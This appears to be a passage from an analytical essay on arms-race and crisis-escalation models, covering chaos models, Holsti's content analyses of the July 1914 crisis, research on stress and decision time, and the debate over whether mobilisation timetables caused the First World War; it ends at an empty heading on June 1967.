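Another group of models produces chaos rather than smooth curves. A mathematical system is chaotic if it follows exact rules but tiny differences in its starting point grow until prediction is impossible. Alvin Saperstein, a physicist at Wayne State University in Detroit, argued in 1984 that war breaks out when relations between states become chaotic. The Los Angeles Times' *Can You Calculate the Unpredictable?* quotes his description of war as a "breakdown in predictability", in which a faulty warning radar or a disobeyed order can lead to large, unforeseen changes.

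His model has two states, each of which sets the share of its available resources that it spends on arms once a year. As Jürgen Scheffran explains in the volume edited by Gleditsch, the equations are quadratic, which allows a response to rise and then fall again. The simplest pair of this kind is

next x = r y(1 − y), next y = r x(1 − x)

where r is the strength of the response. At first a state spends more as its rival spends more, but beyond a certain point it spends less.

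Suppose both states begin at the same share. With r at 2.8, the shares settle at about 64%, even if the starting figure is slightly wrong. With r at 3.8, they never settle. If both states start at 20%, they are spending 80% thirteen years later, but if both start at 20.1%, they are spending 55%. An analyst who misjudged the opening budgets by a tenth of a percentage point would have no useful forecast.

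The same calculation shows that the model is artificial, since at this strength the share can drop from 95% one year to 18% the next, and no government plans like that. Saperstein told the Los Angeles Times that his model was rudimentary and that the data were hard to get and interpret. He hoped that a better version would show policymakers which conditions to avoid.

The larger difficulty is inferring war from unpredictability. Grossmann and Mayer-Kress (1989), in *Chaos in the international arms race*, studied similar equations and added a term that restrains spending near an upper cost limit. They objected that chaos within fixed limits is not a war or a global crisis. Two budgets can fluctuate unpredictably for decades without either side attacking. They considered the real danger to be instability, when arms grow without limit. Even so, *Complex dynamics and control of arms race* (1997)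 again equated the transition to chaos with the transition to war, and applied a method for steering the model back to order.

Grossmann and Mayer-Kress have the stronger argument. Wars can also be predictable, as the one between the United States and Japan was by late 1941. Saperstein's idea is more useful as a warning about control, because an official who promises to raise the pressure on a rival by exactly the right amount is assuming that small errors stay small. Saperstein (1986), in *Chaos and Determinism*, pointed out that being mathematical doesn't make a model predictive.

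In the chaos models, both fast and slow reactions can be destabilising. Scheffran lists hectic responses and delays in processing information among the causes of chaotic behaviour. The yearly time step is itself a kind of delay, because each state acts on last year's figure and cannot correct itself until the next year. In *Chaos and the arms race* (Physics World, 1998), Masaki Tomochi and Mitsuo Kono of Chuo University in Tokyo describe a version of Richardson's model in which slow responses to crises make behaviour more chaotic and more dangerous. But when Saperstein and Mayer-Kress simulated the American plan for missile defence in 1988, a steep increase in production rates led to a chaotic switch from offence to defence. These results resemble the rule in the lagged equations, where a strong response or a late one is tolerable alone, but the two together cause instability.

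### What would fix the coefficients

None of these models can show whether a particular pair of states is near its limit, because nobody knows the coefficients. For an arms race, researchers would need to know when each government decided to buy weapons and what it knew about its rival at the time. They can't distinguish a two-month lag from a ten-month lag using annual totals, yet in the worked example the shorter lag produces calm and the longer one produces growing swings.

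They also need a measure of arms that matches the theory. Spending is a yearly flow, while a rival fears the weapons that have accumulated. *A time-integrated Richardson model* (2001) therefore adds up scaled defence spending over time, and reports that the resulting variables can be estimated robustly from historical data. This helps measure x and y but does not show whether reaction and restraint have the same lag.

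For a crisis, the record would have to give a time for each step between an act and the response to it. It would also need a scale of severity that doesn't depend on press coverage. Restraint would need separate evidence, such as ammunition stocks, losses, orders to hold back and warnings from allies, because otherwise weak reaction and strong restraint look the same. Observations would have to be more frequent than responses, so daily scores are useless for forces that respond within an hour.

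Even with a perfect record of one crisis, it would be hard to tell whether fast reactions caused the escalation, because states that expect a fight prepare to respond quickly. The best evidence would come from a change in the lag unrelated to the quarrel, such as a new communications link between two rivals whose aims stayed the same. Two automated systems would be easier to study. Engineers could run a simulated attack on each one, measure the size and timing of its response, and see whether the response weakened as its own losses mounted.

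The models are harder to apply to people because they treat the strength of the reaction, k, and the lag, τ, as independent. If leaders who feel short of time see more hostility in a rival's moves, or think of fewer ways to answer them, then cutting τ also raises k. A change that looks stabilising in Hill's equations could then raise kl above ab and make the race unstable.

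## Whether lack of time narrows leaders' judgement: Holsti's crisis studies

At Stanford University in the 1960s, the political scientists Robert North, Ole Holsti and Richard Brody made the most systematic early attempt to find out whether time pressure affected leaders' judgement in a real crisis. They collected what European leaders wrote in the weeks before the First World War and turned it into numbers.

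### From act to perception to response

The Stanford group assumed that leaders respond to what they think a rival's act means, which may differ from what the rival intended. The political scientist Charles Hermann made the same assumption in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969). He treated a crisis as a stimulus and a decision as the response, but insisted on describing the stimulus as the leaders saw it.

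Holsti, Brody and North, in *Violencia y hostilidad*, the Spanish version of a 1964 conference paper, set out a model with four parts:

- S, the stimulus: what the other side does
- r: how leaders describe the other side's conduct towards them
- s: how they describe their own conduct and intentions towards the other side
- R, the response: what they then do

On 29 July 1914 Russia ordered a partial mobilisation to deter Austria-Hungary (S). German leaders saw it as a serious threat to themselves (r). Within hours they were threatening to mobilise (s), and three days later they did (R). That response was a new stimulus for Russia.

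If leaders always read acts accurately, the act alone would predict the response, as it does in Richardson's equations, and r and s would add nothing. A story in the notes to Holsti's *The 1914 Case* (1965) shows why the group doubted this. On 25 July the Tsar approved a list of forces to mobilise against Austria-Hungary and added "and Baltic" by hand, which brought in the Baltic fleet. None of his ministers pointed out that this was a hostile act towards Germany. The Russian fleet was no match for the German one, but the Kaiser calculated that its torpedo boats could close the Danish straits within 16 hours. He recalled Japan's surprise attack on Port Arthur in 1904 and ordered his own fleet home, although his chancellor had asked him to leave it in Norway.

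### Coding the July crisis

The group used every available document dated from 27 June to 4 August 1914 and signed by someone with the authority to commit Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany or Russia. For Britain, this included the king, the prime minister, the foreign secretary and his senior official. The researchers extracted more than 5,000 perceptions from the documents. For each one, they recorded who held the perception, whom it was about, what that party was seen as doing or feeling, and towards whom. In 986 of these, a leader described hostility between the Dual Alliance of Germany and Austria-Hungary and the Triple Entente of Britain, France and Russia.

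Readers scored the intensity of each perception from 1 to 9. They also scored the violence of 354 military acts, which the researchers took from military histories and newspapers. The researchers then divided the crisis into 12 periods with about the same number of documents in each.

Of the five attitudes they measured, only hostility had a clear independent link with violent action. With friendship, frustration, satisfaction and the desire to change the status quo held constant, its correlation with violence was 0.64. The next step was to see which part of the model best predicted each coalition's acts:

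| Predictor of a coalition's own violence | Dual Alliance | Triple Entente |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's preceding acts (S) | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Hostility seen in the rival (r) | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Own hostility expressed (s) | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Holsti and colleagues concluded that the Entente, which entered the crisis late, had responded fairly closely to what its rival did, while the Dual Alliance, involved almost from the start, had acted more in line with its own stated hostility. They also found that the Dual Alliance read more hostility into the Entente's acts than was warranted, and that the Entente read less into the Dual Alliance's acts than was warranted.

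These correlations are weak evidence for the model, because almost everything about the crisis intensified during July. The period number alone, from 1 to 12, correlates with violence at 0.72 for the Dual Alliance and 0.83 for the Entente, higher than any predictor in the table. With only 12 periods, the difference between 0.46 and 0.68 could easily be due to chance.

The contrast in perception has a different weakness. In five of the 12 periods, the researchers coded no statement by an Entente leader as perceiving hostility from the Dual Alliance. They entered these periods as zero on a scale that starts at 1, and so counted silence as extreme under-reaction. Without those periods, the Entente also perceived slightly more hostility than its rival's acts warranted, and the difference between the coalitions is no longer distinguishable from chance. The silence may still indicate that Entente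 leaders didn't feel threatened, since they would probably have written about it if they had. But it doesn't show that they considered a hostile act and underrated it.

In an earlier test directly relevant to threat spirals, Dina Zinnes, another member of the group, found that states expressed more hostility when they saw themselves as targets of it. But when one state expressed hostility towards another, the second did not become more likely to perceive it or to return it. Those correlations were negative, possibly because of how she had designed the research. In these data, leaders acted on fears that did not clearly follow from what the other side had said.

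### Time, options and messages

*The 1914 Case* turned from hostility to decision-making. Holsti expected that, as stress rose, leaders would treat time as more important and think more about the immediate future than the distant one. He also expected them to see few choices for themselves and their allies but many for their enemies, and the flow of messages to overload them.

To test the first of these ideas, Holsti ranked the 12 periods by how often leaders referred to time as a factor in their decisions. He then compared the five periods from 29 July onwards with the seven before, using the Mann-Whitney U test, which counts how often a period from one group ranks ahead of a period from the other. If all five late periods ranked above all seven early ones, U would be zero, which would happen by chance 1 time in 792. Agreement between the document coders was 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

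Holsti extended this work in a 1972 book that compared 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis. According to Paul (1995), in *Time Pressure and War Initiation*, Holsti found strong evidence that leaders think more about time as a crisis intensifies, and focus more on the near future. He called time pressure probably the "most pernicious attribute of a crisis".

However, leaders who mention time more often in the last week before a war may simply have less of it. The count shows that they felt hurried. To show that hurry damaged their judgement, one would also need evidence that they overlooked something they would have noticed with more time.

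The evidence on how leaders saw their options comes closer to showing narrowed judgement. When Russia mobilised, the Kaiser wrote, "Then I must mobilize too!", and told the Tsar that the Tsar could still avert disaster. He thought Britain could calm the crisis at once with a serious word to Russia and France. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, thought mediation could begin if only Germany would "press the button". Both men were probably right about what other governments could do, but they may have overlooked how much they could do themselves.

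Leaders also have a tactical reason to claim that they have no choice, since it leaves the other side to choose between backing down and war. Holsti recognised this and checked the most private papers, including the Kaiser's notes in the margins of dispatches, and found much the same pattern as in the rest. An objection that is harder to answer is that some options really had closed long before anyone was under stress. Russia's generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone, and Germany's chief of staff insisted that he could not redirect his army to the east at the last minute. Years of planning had narrowed the choices, so more time in July would have helped only if it had been enough to write new plans.

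The flow of messages grew during July. The 12 periods contain roughly equal amounts of material, but one covers the 14 days from 3 to 16 July, while each day from 26 to 31 July is its own period. Leaders were therefore producing about 14 times as much each day at the end of the month as in that earlier period, and about half the material comes from the last six days. Holsti discussed how to define overload but did not settle the question. A foreign ministry might cope with a fourteenfold increase by working through the night, or it might miss an important telegram.

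### The capacity to delay

Schelling's remedy for hasty decisions was to build forces that could survive an attack, so that governments could wait before responding. In a footnote, Holsti asked whether a "capacity to delay response" would have changed the outcome in 1914. He admitted that he could only speculate, but noted that no state at the time could have used a sudden attack to cripple another's ability to fight back, so in that sense they all had the capacity to delay. Yet during the final week of the crisis, their leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could launch such an attack and intended to.

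He concluded that this capacity helps only if leaders expect to gain more from waiting than from acting at once, and are willing to believe that the other side's leaders see things the same way. A government with invulnerable submarines meets the first condition fairly easily, but it may still fail the second if it believes its rival is bent on war. That belief would also affect whether its leaders used the extra minutes from faster warning to check a report or to strike first.

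### Did reactions get stronger as time ran out?

Holsti and colleagues published scores that allow a rough check of whether less time led to a stronger reaction. The averages below are split where Holsti divided the crisis for his time test.

| Average score | Dual Alliance, to 28 July | Dual Alliance, from 29 July | Entente, to 28 July | Entente, from 29 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's preceding acts (S) | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
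| Hostility seen in the rival (r) | 4.4 | 6.1 | Mostly none recorded | 6.1 |
| Own hostility expressed (s) | 3.7 | 5.6 | Mostly none recorded | 4.7 |
| Own acts (R) | 4.7 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

For the Dual Alliance, the gap between perception and events did widen in the last week. The hostility its leaders saw exceeded the violence of the Entente's acts by about half a point before 29 July and by almost a full point afterwards. Readers scored words and acts on separate scales, so the size of either gap means little, but the increase is what one would expect if pressure distorts perception.

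The Dual Alliance's acts do not follow the same pattern. They exceeded the Entente's by 0.8 points in the early periods and by less than 0.5 in the last week. The largest excess, 2.8 points, came between 21 and 25 July, when Austria-Hungary delivered the ultimatum to Serbia after preparing it for about two weeks. Holsti and colleagues described 1914 as two overlapping crises. One was a planned local war that had little to do with what the other great powers were doing. The other was an unforeseen slide into a general war.

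On these figures, leaders saw more danger as time ran out, but their acts did not become more disproportionate. The test is crude because it covers only 12 periods and its violence score treats quite different military acts alike. But it still counts against the simple claim that haste raises the reaction coefficient, because the most disproportionate move of the crisis was also one of the least hurried.

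### Cuba in 1962

The Stanford group also studied the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 for comparison, because the 1914 data showed little about when an exchange of threats dies down instead of spiralling.

The length of the two crises alone doesn't explain the difference. In 1914, 37 days passed between the assassination at Sarajevo and Britain's entry into the war. The missile crisis lasted 13 days, from when Kennedy learned of the missiles to when the Soviets agreed to remove them. But for the first six days, before it announced that it knew about the missiles, the American government could discuss its options without having to answer new Soviet moves.

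Paul reports that Holsti found rising concern about time in both crises, so that concern can't by itself distinguish the crisis that led to war from the one that didn't. The psychologist David Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, found that the two crises differed in how each side reported the other's statements and its own. He measured how much of the language in these reports and paraphrases concerned power. In 1914, British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents increasingly exaggerated the power language in the other side's statements and played it down in their own side's. Anyone who relied on these reports would have felt more threatened than the original words justified. American and Soviet newspapers in 1962 showed no such pattern.

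*War Motives*, a set of results from the University of Michigan, compares the messages that governments sent each other. It subtracts a score for affiliation, or concern for friendly relations, from a score for power:

| Power minus affiliation | Early in the crisis | Late in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| July 1914, Britain and Germany | −8.33 | 3.33 |
| Cuba 1962, United States and Soviet Union | 10.67 | −10.50 |

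In 1914 the balance shifted towards power, and in 1962 it shifted strongly towards friendly relations. By the same measures, in a set of nine paired crises, those that ended in war had more power language and less affiliation language than those that didn't.

Leaders who have decided to settle will write friendlier letters, so the change in language may be a result of the decision rather than a cause of it. Winter's finding about distorted reports is less open to this objection, because a government doesn't choose how the other side's newspapers paraphrase it. However, his evidence for 1914 includes diplomatic documents, while his evidence for 1962 comes only from newspapers, so part of the contrast could come from the difference in sources.

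The Cuban missile crisis may also be a poor model of clear thinking. *Rationality at the Brink* argues that leaders in a crisis want to avoid both humiliation and war, but any policy that reduces the risk of one increases the risk of the other. When the situation is ambiguous, they tend to suppress this conflict and persuade themselves that a single policy serves both aims. The article says Kennedy's reasoning in 1962 fits this pattern. If so, the peaceful outcome doesn't show that the leaders' judgement was sound.

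### Two famous crises

Jervis (1967) critically examined the Stanford content analyses in *The Costs of the Scientific Study of Politics*, two years after *The 1914 Case* appeared. A basic difficulty with such methods is that they treat a statement as a direct record of what its writer thought, when diplomats write to persuade, to reassure an ally or to build a record that will look good later. Counting statements also gives a remark that changed a minister's mind the same weight as one that nobody read.

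The choice of cases is a separate problem. Holsti and colleagues picked 1914 partly because it was better documented than any comparable crisis, and partly because it was the classic example of escalation. A crisis chosen because it escalated can show how hurried leaders thought before a war, but not how often equally hurried leaders avoided one. Adding the Cuban missile crisis, which ended peacefully, helps only a little, because it differs from 1914 in its weapons, the number of states involved and much else. Hermann cites the American secretary of state Dean Rusk, who counted 47 international political crises between 1961 and the middle of 1966.

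The Stanford group acknowledged the danger of generalising from one case. Holsti added that scientific and practical standards might differ. If only one crisis in ten resembled 1914, a social scientist might reject the hypotheses, but a government with nuclear weapons could take little comfort from the other nine. That is a good reason to prepare for the rare case, though it doesn't show that lack of time makes a crisis turn out like 1914.

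McCormick's (1975) attempt to extend this work shows how hard time pressure is to measure. In *Decisions, Events and Perceptions in International Crises*, a study sponsored by the Pentagon's research agency, he coded public statements by Israeli leaders before the wars of 1967 and 1973 to measure their sense of threat and of time pressure. His threat index rose sharply several days before both wars. It predicted violent conflict about five days ahead and accounted for 82% of the variation, while the two sides' actions did not predict escalation ahead of time. His measure of time pressure was not sensitive enough to be useful.

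McCormick's sources may partly explain the failure. A leader facing a deadline has good reason not to mention it in a speech, and Holsti could use private papers that governments had released long after the event. McCormick's result is therefore weak evidence about whether Israeli leaders felt hurried.

McCormick's index of Israeli fears rose before both the 1967 and 1973 wars, so it may be a useful warning sign. But Israel struck first in 1967, while Egypt and Syria did in 1973, so Israeli fear can't have caused both attacks in the same way. McCormick had not yet checked how often the index rose when no war followed, and he recommended doing so before anyone relied on it.

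### What stress does to judgement

Unlike historians, psychologists can vary time pressure on purpose. Shapiro and Gilbert (1975), in *Crisis Management*, reviewed more than 100 studies of decision-making under stress and summarised their findings in 81 propositions. They judged the evidence on time pressure to be among the strongest. People who feel more pressed for time consider fewer alternatives, choose wrongly more often, and tend to decide before they have to.

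Leaders who consider fewer alternatives in a crisis can be much less likely to find one that works. Suppose there are five possible answers to a rival's move and only one would be acceptable to both sides. A government that examines four of them, chosen at random, has an 80% chance of finding it. If it has time for only two, the chance falls to 40%, even though nobody has become more hostile or less intelligent.

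Leaders tend to decide early, so those who still feel rushed may not use the extra time to think that automation is meant to provide. A warning system might do more good if it also showed them clearly how long they could safely wait.

Shapiro and Gilbert's standard of proof was fairly lenient. They required two sound studies, plus either evidence from real decisions or a finding that intuitively seemed to apply to such decisions. Another of their well-supported conclusions was that established groups manage crises better than improvised ones. Yet in 1962, in the crisis usually considered the better managed of the two, Kennedy relied on a group he had assembled for the occasion.

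Alexander George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, described the relationship between stress and performance as an inverted U. Moderate stress improves performance, perhaps because people concentrate harder, but beyond some point more stress makes it worse. Attention suffers, thinking becomes rigid, and people take a shorter and narrower view of the problem.

The curve is difficult to use because the turning point varies between people and tasks, and even from day to day for the same person doing the same task. It also depends on the group around the leader. Shapiro and Gilbert listed the location of this point among the questions that research had not settled. Without knowing it, an adviser can't say whether cutting a president's decision time from 20 minutes to 10 would improve or impair his thinking.

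Most of the experimental subjects were students working alone on fairly simple tasks. George pointed out that political leaders are older, have usually learned to cope with hard decisions and have staff who can catch their errors. Staff can also make things worse, for example by blocking information. The experiments are therefore better evidence that time pressure can harm judgement than they are of how much it harms the judgement of a cabinet.

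In George's own account, several steps lie between a threatening event and a bad decision. A leader has to see the event as a threat to something he values, which produces anxiety or fear. How he copes with that fear then affects how he handles information. When China intervened in the Korean War, President Truman first blamed his Republican opponents, then settled down to deal with the crisis. George thought this kind of defensive reaction could even be useful, because it gives a person time to recover and think constructively.

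That recovery takes time, and a sudden crisis may not allow it. This seems the most persuasive reason to worry about very short decision times. A leader with a day can have a bad first hour and still decide well, but one with ten minutes may have to act on his first reaction. Holsti's documents don't provide a direct test of this, because even in the last week of July 1914 leaders had hours or days between major decisions.

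### Deadlines years away

The time pressure that leaders feel in a crisis may have begun long before it. Paul separates immediate time pressure, which arises at the height of a crisis, from intermediate time pressure, which can last for up to about three years. Under intermediate pressure, leaders believe they have limited time to use a military advantage or exploit a rival's weakness before the situation turns against them. A crisis can make this long-standing worry urgent.

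He also borrows a definition of short time from the political scientist John Oneal, who compared the time available with the time a government needs to carry out its preferred course. A week is ample for a telephone call but short for moving an army that needs two weeks to mobilise. By this standard, faster communications relieve time pressure only if slow communication was causing it.

Germany before 1914 is one of Paul's clearest cases. From 1912 its leaders watched Russia rebuild its army and expected Russian military power to grow by 40% by 1917. The chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told a conference in December 1912 that war was inevitable and "the sooner the better". He had been arguing for an early war for a year and a half when he warned, during the July crisis, that every hour of delay made things worse. His words from July, read alone, would wrongly suggest that he was only panicking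 about lost hours.

Political support can run out too. In 1990 General Colin Powell suggested containing Iraq with sanctions and military pressure, which he thought might take a year or two. President Bush replied that he didn't think there was "time politically for that strategy".

Paul argues that changes in military strength, alliances and strategy lead to war mainly when leaders also feel that time is running out. His evidence comes largely from wars, but he mentions a case in which a state let an opportunity pass. In 1962, while India was fighting China, Pakistan had a chance to attack in Kashmir. Time pressure might have encouraged it to do so, but strong opposition from Kennedy, its ally, kept it from attacking.

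If Paul is right, some of the urgency that Holsti found in the documents of July 1914 came from decisions about war and peace that leaders had been considering for years.

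## Whether fast reactions have brought on wars

The First World War is the standard example of a war caused by fast reactions, and the last stage of the crisis before it certainly moved quickly. Russia ordered its whole army to mobilise late in the afternoon of 30 July 1914, Germany had reliable news of the order before noon the next day, and by the evening of 4 August Europe's five strongest powers were at war.

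### Twelve days in 1914

After the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo on 28 June, Austria-Hungary took 25 days to present its demands to Serbia, which it blamed for the killing. *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe* (Zagare, 2009) and *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) give most of the dates and times for what followed.

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| 23 July | At 6 p.m. Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum with 48 hours to reply |
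| 24 July | Russian ministers agree in principle to mobilise against Austria-Hungary if it attacks Serbia; Britain proposes mediation by four powers |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts most of the demands; Austria-Hungary breaks off relations; Russia secretly begins to prepare for mobilisation |
| 26 July | The first reports of the Russian preparations reach Berlin |
| 27 July | Germany's foreign secretary says it won't mobilise if Russia mobilises only against Austria-Hungary |
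| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia by telegram; Russia announces a partial mobilisation for the next day |
| 29 July | Austrian gunboats shell Belgrade; Germany warns Russia to stop mobilising; the Tsar approves a general mobilisation, then cancels it |
| 30 July | Before dawn Germany urges Austria-Hungary to negotiate; in the afternoon the Tsar approves general mobilisation again |
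| 31 July | Austria-Hungary mobilises against Russia; Germany starts preliminary mobilisation and sends ultimatums to Russia (12 hours) and France (18 hours) |
| 1 August | France and Germany mobilise; Germany declares war on Russia |
| 2 August | German troops occupy Luxembourg; Germany gives Belgium 12 hours to let its army through |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany |

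Austria-Hungary had no military reason to hurry, since its chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had said the army could not invade Serbia before about 12 August. The foreign minister, Count Berchtold, declared war two weeks before that, largely to forestall mediation.

German leaders wanted Vienna to move fast because, according to Zagare, they thought a quick blow against Serbia might be over before Russia could respond. If they were right, Austria-Hungary's slow preparations in July 1914 helped turn a local war into a European one, and a faster attack would have been safer for every country except Serbia.

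### Armies on rails

The continental armies kept only some of their soldiers in uniform. When a government mobilised, reservists reported to depots, collected their equipment and boarded trains for the frontier, and within two weeks the army had multiplied in size. Staff officers fixed the order of the trains long in advance, because one late train could hold up everything behind it. At the height of the German deployment, a train crossed the Rhine at Cologne about every ten minutes. The plans worked quickly because nobody had to make decisions once mobilisation began, but this also made them hard to change.

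In the middle of the crisis, Russia announced a partial mobilisation, covering only the military districts of Odessa, Kiev, Moscow and Kazan, and said it had no intention of attacking Germany. The generals then told the ministers that they had no plan for a partial mobilisation. According to Van Evera, they warned that improvising one would throw the railways into confusion and leave Russia unable to mobilise in the north if Germany joined in. The ministers now had to choose between full mobilisation and backing down.

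Other news made restraint look pointless. On 27 July Germany had said it would tolerate a mobilisation aimed only at Austria-Hungary, but two days later its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, warned that even this would lead Germany to mobilise. The Tsar also believed, wrongly, that Austria-Hungary had already mobilised against Russia, and he gave the Kaiser this as his reason for the general mobilisation.

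German mobilisation led straight to an attack because of Germany's war plan. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and Russia would take longer to assemble its army. The German staff therefore meant to leave few troops in the east, defeat France first, and then move against Russia. Every day that Russia prepared before Germany started left Germany less time to defeat France.

The route into France also ran through the Belgian railway junction of Liège. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, wanted its tunnels and bridges intact, so his troops had to take the town before the Belgians could fortify the gaps between its forts. Other armies could mobilise and then wait at the frontier while diplomats talked, but the German army had to enter Belgium within days.

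### Fast and slow telegrams

The telegraph cut the response lag between governments to about a day. German officials confirmed Russia's general mobilisation roughly 18 hours after the order, and began their own preliminary measures little more than an hour later. Van Evera calculates that by mobilising first, a state could gain a lead of two to four days at most over its rival.

Appeals for restraint travelled just as fast. On the evening of 29 July, clerks in the St Petersburg telegraph office were preparing to send the order for general mobilisation when a telephone call stopped them. The Tsar had changed his mind after learning that the Kaiser was trying to mediate. He reinstated the order less than a day later. Before the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, went to ask for it again, the chief of staff promised that this time he would smash his telephone so that nobody could reach him with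 another cancellation.

Berlin sent Vienna contradictory advice by telegraph. At 2.55 and 3 a.m. on 30 July 1914, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, sent two telegrams pressing Austria-Hungary to talk to Russia. Later that day Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise. Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, reportedly asked who was in charge in Berlin.

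Delayed messages could also cause alarm. On 21 July the French ambassador in Berlin wrote that Germany might be taking its first steps towards mobilisation. His dispatch did not reach Paris until 28 July, for reasons that remain unclear, and General Joseph Joffre, the head of the French army, concluded that the Germans had already been preparing in secret for a week.

### War by timetable

In *War by Timetable* (1969), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor made the best-known case that the railways brought on the First World War. He argued that no government had planned a general war in 1914, and that the mobilisation schedules turned a diplomatic crisis into one. Barbara Tuchman had told a similar story in *The Guns of August* (1962), in which heads of state try to draw back while "the pull of military schedules" drags them on.

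An episode on the evening of 1 August seems to bear them out. A telegram from the German ambassador in London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war. The Kaiser told Moltke to send the whole army east, and Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. The Kaiser still halted the move into Luxembourg for a few hours, until London made clear there was no such offer. After the war, the general who had run the army's railway section published calculations to show that he could have moved four of the seven western armies east by the middle of August. If he was right, the timetable was more flexible than Moltke claimed, but the Kaiser had no way to know that at the time.

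Taylor's argument does not explain why the generals wrote such plans. Van Evera blames a "cult of the offensive", a belief across Europe that attackers had the advantage, when machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence. The French general Ferdinand Foch tried to prove that better guns helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. He ignored that men in trenches are harder to hit than men running at them.

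Leaders who favored the offensive thought a small delay could lose them the war. Joffre told the French cabinet that each day's delay in calling up reservists would mean giving up ten to twelve miles of territory. But Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought Germany could start mobilizing two or three days after Russia and still finish first.

Van Evera concludes that the First World War was pre-emptive "in some modest measure". He has to infer this, because the leaders left little direct evidence of their motives. One clue is that governments tried to hide four of the five moves he considers most important: Russia's early preparations and its general mobilisation, France's early preparations, and Germany's plan to seize Liège. They would have had little reason to hide these moves unless they thought a head start was worth having.

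If he is right, the speed of the trains was less dangerous than a mistaken belief about how much a day's lead mattered. With the same railways, governments that trusted their own defences could have let a rival mobilise first. In Schelling's terms, the cult of the offensive made being attacked first look far worse than attacking first, so a smaller risk of being attacked was enough to make a strike seem worthwhile.

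### What the leaders knew

Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military schedules overwhelmed the politicians. In an earlier study that Zagare follows, he argued that Russia's leaders understood that general mobilisation would probably mean war with Germany, and so chose war when they ordered mobilisation. In the 2017 forum by Jervis and colleagues, he adds that if the Russians had thought their early preparations harmless, they could have made them openly.

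He is also astonished by how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, made his most useful offer on 31 July, after Russia had mobilised. He said that if Germany put forward a reasonable proposal and France and Russia refused it, Britain would not enter a war on their side.

Trachtenberg's evidence also supports part of the case he criticises. He cites Ulrich Trumpener's research on German intelligence, which suggests that the German generals pressed for mobilisation mainly because of reports of Russian preparations. That is a threat spiral with a response lag of a day or two. A minister may know that mobilising is dangerous and still feel he has to do it before the other side gets too far ahead. Leaders may also have known less about the last step than Trachtenberg assumes. Moltke had kept the Liège plan so secret that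 even Bethmann apparently learned of it only at the end of July.

In *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, the historian Holger Herwig (2011) rejects the idea of a slide into war altogether. He points out that a group of about five to ten men made the decision in each capital, and that no treaty obliged Germany to support an Austrian attack on Serbia. He also notes that the Tsar and the Kaiser both said no to war during the crisis before their advisers talked them round. Both men therefore had a choice, but their advisers could quickly reverse a decision for peace.

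Zagare calls the war unintended but not accidental, and uses game theory to explain the difference. In his model, one side challenges the status quo, and the other can give in, respond in a limited way or escalate. If the response is limited, the challenger must decide whether to go further. In 1914 Austria-Hungary and Germany expected Russia to stand aside, as it had in the Balkan crisis of 1909. Russia's partial mobilisation was a limited response, meant as a warning. Berlin concluded that Russia would fight if pushed and tried to restrain its ally, but Vienna concluded that Russia would go no further. Even on the night of 31 July, after Russia's general mobilisation, Conrad telegraphed Moltke that he was not sure whether Russia was only threatening.

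On this account, Austria-Hungary acted sensibly on a false belief, and nobody lost control. This is close to the view, which MIT OpenCourseWare attributes to the historian Konrad Jarausch, that Germany took a calculated risk that went wrong. Zagare's model explains well how a war can begin without haste. But it can't show that haste was unimportant, because the players move in turn and it makes no difference whether an hour or a month passes between moves.

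Jack Levy, another political scientist, takes a position between the two camps. According to Zagare, Levy thinks that Germany and Austria-Hungary both preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace, but also that military and political constraints left leaders with extremely hard decisions. Levy has also studied military routines, the standard procedures that let a large army move fast but make it less flexible. These routines narrowed the options late in July, but only after political choices had brought the governments to that point.

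### The same railways without a war

Europe had come through earlier Balkan crises without a general war, although its armies already had railways, the telegraph and faith in attack. *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), a round table that included Levy, discussed this problem for any argument about timetables. In 1912 Austria-Hungary secretly mobilised in Galicia, on the Russian border, and Russian intelligence failed to notice. By the reasoning used to explain 1914, this should have been extremely dangerous, yet no great power went to war.

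Levy and the historian William Mulligan later compared these crises with 1914 and attributed much of the difference to politics. The Balkan wars of 1912–13 had strengthened Serbia and weakened Austria-Hungary's position, and Russia's growing army worried both Vienna and Berlin. Franz Ferdinand, who had argued against attacking Serbia, was dead. The Russian government had also changed. In Trachtenberg's account, which Jervis and colleagues include, Prime Minister Vladimir Kokovtsov, who wanted to avoid confrontation, lost influence to hardliners and then lost his post in early 1914.

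The comparison doesn't entirely rule out speed as a cause of war, because the earlier crises changed how fast governments reacted. According to Van Evera, the Russian command was horrified to learn of the mobilisation in Galicia and resolved not to let it happen again. That made it less willing to wait in 1914. A crisis that ends peacefully can shorten the response lag in the next one.

Historians are unlikely to settle the larger dispute soon. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes a century of debate in which each consensus has proved short-lived. Williamson's *July 1914 revisited and revised* (2014) summarises recent research that shifts some of the responsibility from Germany to the other powers, including Serbia. The evidence on the narrower question of speed seems fairly clear. Fast mobilisation did not create the crisis, but between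 29 and 31 July it cut short settlement attempts that had barely started. Vienna's attitude suggests that another two or three days might not have been enough to reach a settlement.

### June 1967

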